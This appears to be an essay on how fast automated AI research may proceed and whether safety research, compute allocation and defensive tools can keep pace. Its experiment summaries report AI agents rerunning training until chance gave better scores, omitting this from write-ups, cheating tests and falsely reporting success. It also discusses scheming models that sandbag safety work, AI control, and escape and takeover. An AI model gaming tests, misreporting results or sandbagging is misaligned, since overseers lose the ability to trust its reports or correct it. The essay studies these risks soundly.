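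The supply of computing power is currently growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. An intelligence explosion that had to wait for new chips would be slower, but this growth could keep progress going for some time even if r is below 1.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 there will be too little internet text to sustain even today's rate of progress. Developers increasingly have models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works well in mathematics, programming and much of AI research, where a computer can check the result quickly. It may work badly in biology, where checking a result requires a slow experiment. AI could therefore become superhuman at improving AI while remaining much weaker at other sciences.

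Some research tasks may be hard to automate and hold back the rest. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could still cause an explosion in AI progress, but there are no data on which tasks will take longest to automate. Long training runs are another limit, though more efficient training could shorten them.

### What the companies report

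By August 2026, AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's research, with people only supervising. The share had been less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Chan and colleagues date the rise from March, when they put the share at 1 percent. AI at least collaborates closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but it is not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and described them in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

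The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, because people may still do the slowest tasks. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that about 80 percent of the time in sessions with its model Claude is spent waiting for human input. If so, a session would take a fifth as long without the waiting, but the company would also lose whatever that input contributes.

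Pistillo and colleagues cite a more direct sign of acceleration, METR's finding that Anthropic has been improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's internal AI systems probably contributed. How much they contributed is hard to establish, because a new kind of model can also speed up progress without any automation of research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

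### Testing AI against human researchers

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of research, the skill of designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, which they call experimental taste. They wrote eight new tasks in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning language models. The model under test could only describe the experiments it wanted, and a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran them. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

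The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Leading models' efficiency with computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, rather than every 14 months as before. Better judgment about which experiments to run would ease the shortage of computing power, because halving the hours of experiments a researcher needs helps as much as doubling the speed of their chips.

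Models are reaching good solutions much sooner, but the quality of their final results has not accelerated in the same way. Measured against the experts, and ignoring how much computing time the models used, that quality has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

Two other tests were closer to a complete research project. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. Epoch AI judged the results against a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

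GPT-5.6 Sol's version achieved 15 percent of that method's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for the slower training it caused. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning acknowledged that this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up omitted the repeats. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of the original, so implementing a known idea was also difficult.

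*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a July 2026 experiment in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, internet access and thousands of dollars for AI use and computing. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' work. They rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

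The agents had read the literature and run hundreds of experiments without help, and the reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day, based on poor or artificial data. When their own automated reviews raised serious objections, they added caveats and carried on. They also spent less than half of their AI budget. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach.

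### Choosing good experiments without inventing a method

Models can beat experts at choosing experiments and still fail at research, and differences between models explain only part of this. The agents in the July study ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, a gap small enough that it could be chance. Fable 5.1 was 1.68 times as efficient as the best experts in that test, but in Epoch AI's test it tried to implement the published method and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

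Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks differ from open-ended research mainly because they came with a set problem and a score that rose whenever a solution improved. A model could do well by trying sensible variations and keeping whatever worked. Open-ended research has no such score, and a promising idea may look worse than the standard approach for some time. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of their tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

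Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model label 540 solutions by originality, and the results support this explanation. Most solutions either tuned an existing recipe or combined known components, some changed a component substantially, and none contained an invention. The labelling also found no inventions in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. But the human experts' solutions contained none either, so the test mostly shows that people and AI can both do well on these tasks by recombining what is already known. Prime Intellect, an AI company, similarly reports that none of the agents in its own experiments produced a fundamentally new method.

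Epoch AI set a harder standard in another respect, because it compared each model's attempt with a method that researchers had published because it worked. Most human projects would presumably fail that comparison too. A fairer test of whether AI can replace researchers would be to give several human teams the same assignment and see how often they succeed.

Models also handle chance differently from good experimenters. The best human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. This does little harm in a short project with a reliable score, but in a long project, a researcher who mistakes luck for progress may spend months building on a method that has no effect.

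Whether these weaknesses would prevent an explosion depends on how much AI progress comes from inventions and how much from steady refinement. If refinement is enough, current systems can already do much of the required work cheaply. If progress regularly needs new methods, people will remain the bottleneck until AI can invent them. The trend is towards more original work, as solutions that substantially changed a component were very rare before GPT-5.6 Sol and have become more common since. Epoch AI expects models to keep improving and notes that recent ones score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

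### Forecasts of full automation

METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, defined as the time they take a human expert. Chan and colleagues report that this length used to double every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take a person several months. The tasks used to measure such trends are usually easy to specify and check, so the forecast is more reliable for engineering than for choosing what to study.

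Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate of improvement into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, using settings from August 2026. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last rose from 51 to 88 percent. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. The results assume that experimental taste keeps doubling with every 4.6 points that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. They also assume that this rate applies to experiments on thousands of chips as well as on one, and that AI improves as quickly at choosing research problems as at choosing experiments. The July study makes the last assumption the hardest to accept.

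They also applied their result to an economic model of self-improving AI. When AI directed all of the research, progress sustained itself under most plausible assumptions about how much research benefits from better researchers. When a third of the budget still went to human researchers, progress sustained itself under only about half of those assumptions, and under none of them if experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget. The last stretch of automation therefore matters far more than the first. A rise from 1 to 26 percent in Anthropic's figures can look like the start of an explosion, but it may not lead to one.

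### What each speed implies for the peak

To see how these speeds affect the level at which risk peaks, suppose that two years of progress at today's pace would, without any safety work, produce a system with twice the step hazard (an invented figure). Suppose also that safety research continues at its present speed and cuts later hazards by about 8 percent a month, as in the earlier illustrations.

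| Pace of AI progress | Months to the next system | Step hazard compared with the previous system |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 24 | 0.25 |
| Twice today's | 12 | 0.7 |
| Three times today's | 8 | 1.0 |
| Ten times today's | 2.4 | 1.6 |

If AI research moves at less than about three times today's pace, each new system is less dangerous than the last, so early systems are the most dangerous. At faster paces, danger grows with capability. The doubled rate that METR found at Anthropic would still be below this threshold, though the threshold depends on how quickly danger is assumed to grow.

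If r stays as high as Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, progress would not stay near the line for long. On Chan and colleagues' timetable, it would pass three times today's pace about 13 months after full automation and ten times about four months later. Risk would then peak late in the explosion unless safety research also accelerated, and people would have only a few months to recognise the change.

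If a shortage of computing power or new ideas slows research, early human-level systems would stay in use for years. The steps between systems would be safer, but state hazard would have longer to build up, and companies might spend those years handing more decisions to agents they can't fully check. This makes an early peak in risk more likely, or several small peaks if abilities also arrive unevenly.

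If AI progress comes in a burst that fades, AI might pass through several levels in a few months and then slow down at, say, mild superintelligence. The most dangerous months would be during the burst, because most of the unfamiliar systems would appear then. But people would live with mildly superintelligent systems for years afterwards, and the state hazard from those systems could add up to more than the risk from the burst.

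## Whether safety research speeds up as much as capability research

The last table assumed that safety research stays at its present speed. If it accelerates too, the level at which step hazard peaks no longer depends on the pace of AI progress, only on how the two speeds compare. Suppose capability research becomes *c* times as fast and safety research *s* times as fast. Two years' worth of progress then takes 24/*c* months, during which researchers do 24*s*/*c* months' worth of safety work. With the same invented figures as before, the step hazard of each new system, relative to the previous one, is

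2 · e^(−0.086 × 24 × *s*/*c*).

| Speedup of capability research | Speedup of safety research | Step hazard compared with the previous system |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 0.25 |
| 10 times | 5 times | 0.7 |
| 10 times | 3.4 times | 1.0 |
| 10 times | None | 1.6 |

Hazard falls from one system to the next as long as safety research speeds up at least a third as much as capability research. This holds if each new system is twice as dangerous as the last before any safety work. If each were eight times as dangerous, safety research would have to speed up as much as capability research.

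A third is harder to reach than it sounds. If AI makes most safety research ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the human part can be no more than about 22 percent of the original work for safety research as a whole to become 3.4 times as fast.

### What experiments can check

How much research people must keep doing themselves depends largely on how they can tell good work from bad. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" research, they mainly check whether a clear measurement improved. In "normal science", they check whether a hypothesis fits the data, whether it makes new predictions and whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, experiments and proofs can settle little, so people have to rely on thinking questions through,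 and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

Capability research includes a lot of work that aims to improve a measurable score, which is the easiest kind to automate. Much alignment research is normal science, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part. But some alignment research is conceptual, such as deciding what would count as good evidence that a model much smarter than its testers is honest.

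Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to make the rest easier to check. AI researchers could test ways of helping people review difficult work, or study whether a model trained on tasks people can grade behaves equally well on tasks they can't. Safety research might then start behind capability research and catch up. Carlsmith also expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of control could do alignment research as well as the best human experts. If so, somebody would probably have capable enough AI safety researchers for at least a while before a catastrophe. But people might not be able to get that work out of them safely, or might not set aside enough time and computing power for it.

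Capability research has some of the same difficulties as safety research. Companies want AI that does good work in every science, so they have commercial reasons to find ways of checking that work. Carlsmith worries that these methods may come too late in an intelligence explosion to be useful.

As in the misalignment cycle, the AI doing the research may also be the system whose alignment is in doubt. A "scheming" AI, one that secretly pursues its own goals, could pretend to be bad at safety research while doing excellent capability research. Reviewers would need to look for deliberate deception as well as ordinary mistakes. Carlsmith thinks scheming might not arise, or developers might detect or prevent it. They could also try to get good safety research out of a scheming AI, but he finds this option frightening because it would probably require people to be very good at judging the research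 itself.

### A forecast by research area

The researcher Wehner forecast which of ten areas of AI research, five in safety and five in capabilities, will be the first to move ten times as fast as they do today. Wehner scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including feedback quality, data availability, computing needs and how much the work relies on engineering rather than new insights, then combined the scores in a weighted sum.

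Wehner expects research in most capability areas to speed up sooner than safety research. The first tenfold speedups are expected in training efficiency and in the software that turns models into agents, because progress there is easy to verify and makes money. Alignment theory is expected to reach a tenfold speedup last. The exception among the capability areas is better algorithms for a model's initial training, which need a great deal of computing power to test.

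The same scores also provide the main reasons to doubt that safety research will lag far behind. Safety research is less limited by computing power, and parts of it are mostly engineering, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and "AI control", which aims to prevent harm even from misaligned models. Wehner expects both to speed up relatively early. An agent that can write code and run experiments is useful in either field, so safety researchers get many of their tools from capability research. Better models are also better subjects for safety research, since some kinds of misbehaviour are rare or trivial in weak models.

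Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and describes it as very uncertain. The results are sensitive to the weights, which are personal judgements, and the model leaves out partial automation and the human bottlenecks in each area. A new ability might also speed up every area at almost the same time. One commenter objected that capability research may be harder to automate than the scores imply if it comes to depend on new ideas again. Wehner agreed that the forecast would then be less relevant.

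Which kind of research speeds up first also doesn't show how long the other will lag behind. A lag of two months would hardly matter, but in Wehner's illustration of a dangerous future, capability research becomes ten times as fast in 2030 and alignment research doesn't follow until 2032. With the figures in the table above, those two years would contain ten steps, each 1.6 times as dangerous as the last, so the danger would grow more than a hundredfold.

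### Errors that look like progress

Automated safety research could also appear to keep up when it hasn't. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could happen even if the agents aren't scheming. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps show that the next is safe, then hands the research over to it. At each stage, the company needs an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model isn't scheming.

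If the agents find no way to align the new model, the company at least knows it has failed. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned that the agents will produce a convincing but wrong assessment. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with planted flaws. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the real model, and human judgement on such questions is often unreliable.

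Other sciences correct such errors over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "ether", until the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon it. In alignment, researchers could discover such an error only when it causes a catastrophe.

Bowkis and colleagues expect these errors to be harder to find when agents make them than when people do. Training agents to win human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. They produce more work than anyone can read carefully, and their arguments may eventually become too difficult for people to follow. Agents' current errors are common, though often easy to catch. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete,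 Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples.

Even correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a weakness. Suppose a company starts with a 50 percent chance that its new model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 5 percent, roughly fifty times higher. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share such weaknesses.

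Bowkis and colleagues give reasons and examples, but they don't estimate how much more often reviewers would miss an agent's errors than a person's. Their argument also applies only to tasks that people can't reliably judge. The most practical response is to give agents safety problems with an objective test of success and see how much that helps.

### An experiment with an objective score

Chan and colleagues cite the experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) as a case of AI beating human experts at safety research. The experiment addresses how people could supervise AI that is smarter than they are. A small language model stands in for the people and a larger one for the smarter AI. The small model labels the training data, making some mistakes, and the researchers try to get the larger model to perform better than the small one.

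Each method's score is its "performance gap recovered". A score of 0 means the larger model (the student) does no better than the small one (the teacher), and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. For instance, if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and training on correct labels would give 80 percent, a student that reaches 75 percent has closed 15 of the 20 points and scores 0.75. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The models had 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

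Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of AI use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because the researchers only tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited attempts for scoring.

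The best method transferred unevenly to two other tasks. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports scores of 0.94 for checking mathematics and 0.47 for checking code. Another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics and failed on code. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had scored 0.78 on the original task and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

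The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so they ignored the teacher. Others worked out correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching how the score changed. People still contributed by giving each agent a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without this, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and progressed more slowly.

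Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. The new bottleneck may be hard to remove. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how well agents create benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems, and found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with the ideas. It also found that current agents can't reliably identify where cheating occurs in a piece of research.

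### Ten known kinds of misbehaviour

A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten problems, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests, all of which have public benchmarks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train the behaviour out of a small model, and each attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip.

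For all ten problems, the leading method also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team chose for further testing kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not affect how well they did.

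However, the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the study, has a more cautious title and calls the human ideas "one-shot". The training may also have made the small models worse at following instructions. Their scores for this fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These drops could be due to chance, but the team's check for lost ability would have missed any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

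In the result most relevant to an intelligence explosion, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated test of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. If this continues to work, each generation could do much of the alignment training for the next in little time.

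This partly answers Bowkis and colleagues, because each method is judged by its benchmark score and no reviewer has to be persuaded. But it doesn't show that the benchmarks measure what matters in a much more capable model. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise, and that agents can't improve a score for misbehaviour that nobody yet knows how to measure. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same training hoping for a lucky score. None of the methods they reported came from those attempts, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

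Chen and colleagues also expect safety research to slow down as the problems get harder. An agent that needs half an hour to test an idea can try up to 96 in two days. Some misbehaviour may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and an agent studying it could test very few ideas in the same two days. Capability research would often still have quick feedback, so it could pull ahead even if the two had kept pace until then.

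### Computing power for safety

AI systems may be cheap and tireless safety researchers, but they still need computing power. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni) reports that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety. For research done by AI, the share was 12 percent. If work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the true safety shares may be higher. The higher share for research done by AI suggests that Anthropic isn't neglecting safety when it automates research, though one week is a small sample and computing power is a measure of effort rather than results.

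Published papers are a poor substitute for such figures. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that companies rarely publish work that improves their best models, so counting papers overstates safety's share. OpenAI set a more ambitious target in 2023, when it promised to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then for aligning superintelligence over the next four years. A group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio has also called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

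*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines where extra computing power for safety research should come from. Its model starts with 50 percent of computing power going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, taken from the AI Futures Project's example. If enough computing power moves from customers to safety research to raise safety's share to 14.8 percent throughout the takeoff period, the modeled chance of catastrophe falls to 58 percent.

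Taking the computing power from capability research instead of customers also gives safety researchers more time before each new level. At that allocation, each percentage point moved to safety from capability research cuts hazard by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers. But taking it from capability research also delays better products and the date when capability research no longer needs its chips. Gan finds that this sacrifices less than taking computing power from customers if customers could use less than 63.5 percent of all computing power once the takeoff period ends. The same is true if capability research takes more than about 64 percent to begin with. Gan thinks this may be Anthropic's situation, since the company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers.

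More computing power has only a limited effect in this model. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety requires no dedicated computing power, for instance because it comes from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. If that share is *p* percent, safety research runs at

½ + ½ · √(*p*/5)

times its normal speed. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent therefore makes safety research only about a fifth faster. Giving it everything customers now use would make it 2.1 times as fast, well short of the 3.4 times needed to stop hazard from rising in the earlier example, where capability research becomes ten times as fast. To reach that example's one-third threshold, the company would have to stop serving customers and also give safety research half of the computing power it uses for capability research. With less drastic changes,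 safety research could keep up only if AI also made each hour of computing time spent on it much more productive.

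## Which uses of AI arrive first

Safety research is only one way AI can change how dangerous its successors will be. Unlike better solar panels, AI can help people negotiate treaties and do research, so each generation of systems changes the world that the next one enters. If AI first helps software companies repair their code and governments check one another's data centres, a misaligned system that appears later will have fewer ways to escape or spread, and the safety tax needed to keep risk at the same level will be lower. The tax will be higher if AI first helps people make weapons or win over officials, even if the later system is identical.

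### Protective uses and their side effects

Some uses of AI mostly increase danger. Automated capability research makes every later problem arrive sooner, and detailed help with building a biological weapon has few innocent purposes.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes three kinds of uses that could reduce danger, though nearly all of them could also do harm. AI forecasters and fact-checkers would help people see problems coming. Coordination tools would help groups reach agreements and check that others are keeping them. Tools of the third kind would target particular dangers, for example by automating safety research or detecting new pandemics.

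| Use of AI | How it could lower later danger | How it could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive security | Makes it harder for thieves to steal a model, or for a model to copy itself out of a company | Tools that find flaws for defenders also find them for attackers |
| Biosecurity | Screens orders for dangerous DNA and detects outbreaks early | A list of what to screen for could guide an attacker |
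| Forecasting | Warns leaders about new abilities before they arrive | Could show an aggressor when a rival is weakest |
| Verification of agreements | Lets rivals confirm that the other side has slowed down without learning its secrets | Could become a surveillance system for whoever runs it |
| Negotiation and collective decisions | Finds deals that people would miss, including agreements not to race | Could help a small group hold on to power |

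Forethought warns about coordination tools in particular. If AI made it easy for people to commit to carrying out threats, they might race to extort each other, and a society might commit itself to choices before it was wise enough to make them.

A set of AI tools can be more or less protective depending on the order in which the tools arrive. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) gives the example of tools that forecast how and when people might use AI to attack with biological or other weapons. If forecasting is easier to automate than help with weapons, faster AI research gives defenders better forecasts by the time AI can provide any given level of that help. Faster research leaves them worse prepared if forecasting is harder to automate.

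### Two feedback loops

Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI Safety* (March 2025) describes two competing feedback loops. In the capability loop, developers use AI to build more capable AI, which then helps them build the next system. In the safety loop, people use trustworthy AI to get better at making systems safer, judging how dangerous they are, and holding back development when it becomes too dangerous. These improvements let people safely use stronger systems, which help them improve further. Using AI for safety in this way works if the safety loop outpaces or restrains the capability loop.

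The safety loop depends on a range of capability that Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", where AI systems are strong enough to improve safety work dramatically but too weak to disempower people, given the defences in place. If any AI strong enough to help this much is already strong enough to take over, no such range exists and the strategy fails. People can move both limits of the range. Better data and software lower the bottom limit by making weaker models useful. Stronger security and monitoring raise the top limit, because taking over then requires a more capable system.

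AI may pass through even a wide useful range quickly. If the range covers the third quarter of the capability gain in Gan's 18-month scenario, AI passes through it in 1.9 months. Lowering L to include the second quarter adds 4.1 months, while raising U to include the last quarter adds only 1.0. Raising U would also mean that systems in the last quarter could no longer take over. But people who want more time to use AI for safety would gain more by making weaker systems useful, or by holding development back while AI is in the range.

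Treating capability as one quantity also hides the problem that abilities may arrive in an awkward order. A model might hack well enough to escape its developer but still be bad at judging arms-control proposals. The useful range for judging such proposals would then be empty, although the model might still be useful for repairing code.

### How to bring protective tools forward

Forethought suggests four ways to make protective tools arrive sooner. People can collect the data and build the tests that developers need to train a model for a particular job, such as a set of past decision-making errors for an AI adviser to learn from. They can write software around an existing model to make it better at that job, even if the next generation of models will make the software obsolete. They can persuade whoever controls computing power to spend it on protective work. They can also remove obstacles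 that have little to do with AI, such as a confusing interface or a lack of trust in the provider.

Nobody is likely to bring an important tool forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable tools soon after they become possible. Forethought thinks the gain may be only weeks or months for the most profitable ones. Tools with no obvious buyer might arrive many months or even years earlier.

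Weeks could still be enough to put a defence in place before the corresponding threat arrives. In Gan's scenario, an average month covers about 2 percent of the takeoff range during the first quarter and 25 percent during the last. Near the end, a verification system that arrives a month late might therefore miss a quarter of the whole transition.

One advantage of speeding up useful tools is that nobody needs permission to do it. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) points out that a single group can build a useful tool, whereas delaying a dangerous one requires everyone capable of building it to hold back. Speeding up useful tools also provokes less opposition than delaying dangerous ones.

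### Three possible sequences

Forethought's later paper *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three imagined sequences to explore which large changes will come first.

In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. Superintelligence then arrives in a society much like today's, with few tested protective tools.

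In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents spread through many industries before the explosion begins. People learn by trial and error to manage agents of roughly human ability, and society may become richer and more willing to pay for safety. It may also become more unequal and unstable, and governments may struggle to keep up.

If "epistemics" come first, AI changes how people find information and make decisions before it does much on its own. Leaders could then understand their situation far better than anyone can now, as long as the systems they rely on don't mislead them.

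Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous but thinks people give it too much attention, because technology rarely advances in huge jumps and today's systems already seem close to being able to drive large changes. Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work AI automates. It is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and offers companies a large competitive advantage. The companies also have unmatched data on how they do this research. Both arguments could be right. AI might transform research inside a few companies while its effects elsewhere, though large, come too slowly to help.

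Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes tools that could help make the world better informed, including a forecasting tool as easy to use as a search engine, AI negotiators that find deals using confidential information from each side, and trusted systems that monitor sensitive activity without revealing it. These are early designs, and the finished tools may look quite different.

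### Biology

A pathogen spreads by itself, but a vaccine must be tested, manufactured and delivered, and AI can speed up these steps much less than the design. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects computational biology to accelerate far more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments.

Suppose designing a pathogen and designing a vaccine against it each take ten months, and making and distributing the vaccine takes another nine. If AI makes design ten times as fast, then even if both sides start at the same time, the attacker's work shrinks from ten months to one, while the defender's shrinks only from 19 months to ten.

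Faster AI progress also means that AI improves more during the delay. While people waited for the vaccine to reach them, AI would make nine months of progress at today's pace, but the equivalent of seven and a half years at ten times that pace. A danger that began with one fairly weak model could thus persist while several generations of much stronger models appeared.

More computing power would not necessarily help defenders. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that attackers may still have a much easier task even if public institutions have far more computing power. There is little direct evidence on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

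The most promising defences work before anyone knows which pathogen to expect. They include DNA screening, outbreak detection, and safeguards that stop a model from helping an attacker. AI can improve screening and detection, but laboratories and governments still have to install them. The early peak in risk may be low if they do so before models can give serious help with weapons, but if they start afterwards, the hazard lasts until they finish.

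### Cybersecurity

Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could keep pace with each other here. Evidence from 2026 supports this for finding flaws, but much less for fixing them.

In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that defenders could repair important software before similar models became widely available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, and several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

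Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Experts checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious. But by late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The backlog then grew. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a November count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, which found 5,276 distinct, valid flaws of all severities in Anthropic's public record. Only 217 of them, about 4 percent, were marked as fixed. The true number of fixes is probably higher, since some projects fix flaws without announcing it. The reports also varied in quality. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring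 data, examined 34 of them and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

Organisations that control their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Businesses using a tool based on one of Anthropic's public models patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. An organisation can act quickly when it finds the flaws, writes the repairs and releases them itself. Repairs take longer when an outsider has to persuade an overworked volunteer to make them, and users who are slow to install the update add a further delay.

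Attackers have meanwhile become faster. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) summarises Microsoft's security report for the year to June. The median time attackers take to weaponise a flaw after its discovery in the wild has fallen well below 24 hours. Microsoft expects known but unpatched flaws to pile up for several years. Attackers broke in through public-facing applications in 24 percent of the intrusions it investigated, up from 15 percent a year earlier, though this larger share doesn't show whether attacks became more common.

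Google figures quoted in CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* are consistent with this. In 2018, attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw, but now they typically start about a week before a patch exists. The average leaves out flaws that nobody exploits. The comparison also spans eight years, so AI explains at most part of the change.

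Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects AI to keep favouring attackers for now (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders, says UK official*). He argues that an attacker's software gets a clear signal when a break-in works, while a defender's software often gets no such signal, and a mistaken repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Safety research has a similar difficulty.

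By contrast, an article in Lawfare argues that automation helps defence more than attack, because defenders depend on detection while attackers depend on deception. It finds little sign that AI has given state-backed hackers new capabilities. Companies use AI for detection, and Help Net Security's *Security teams are turning to AI to survive alert overload* (2026) reports a World Economic Forum finding that 77 percent of organisations use AI in cybersecurity. Heavy users dealt with breaches about 80 days sooner, although they may have had better security teams to begin with.

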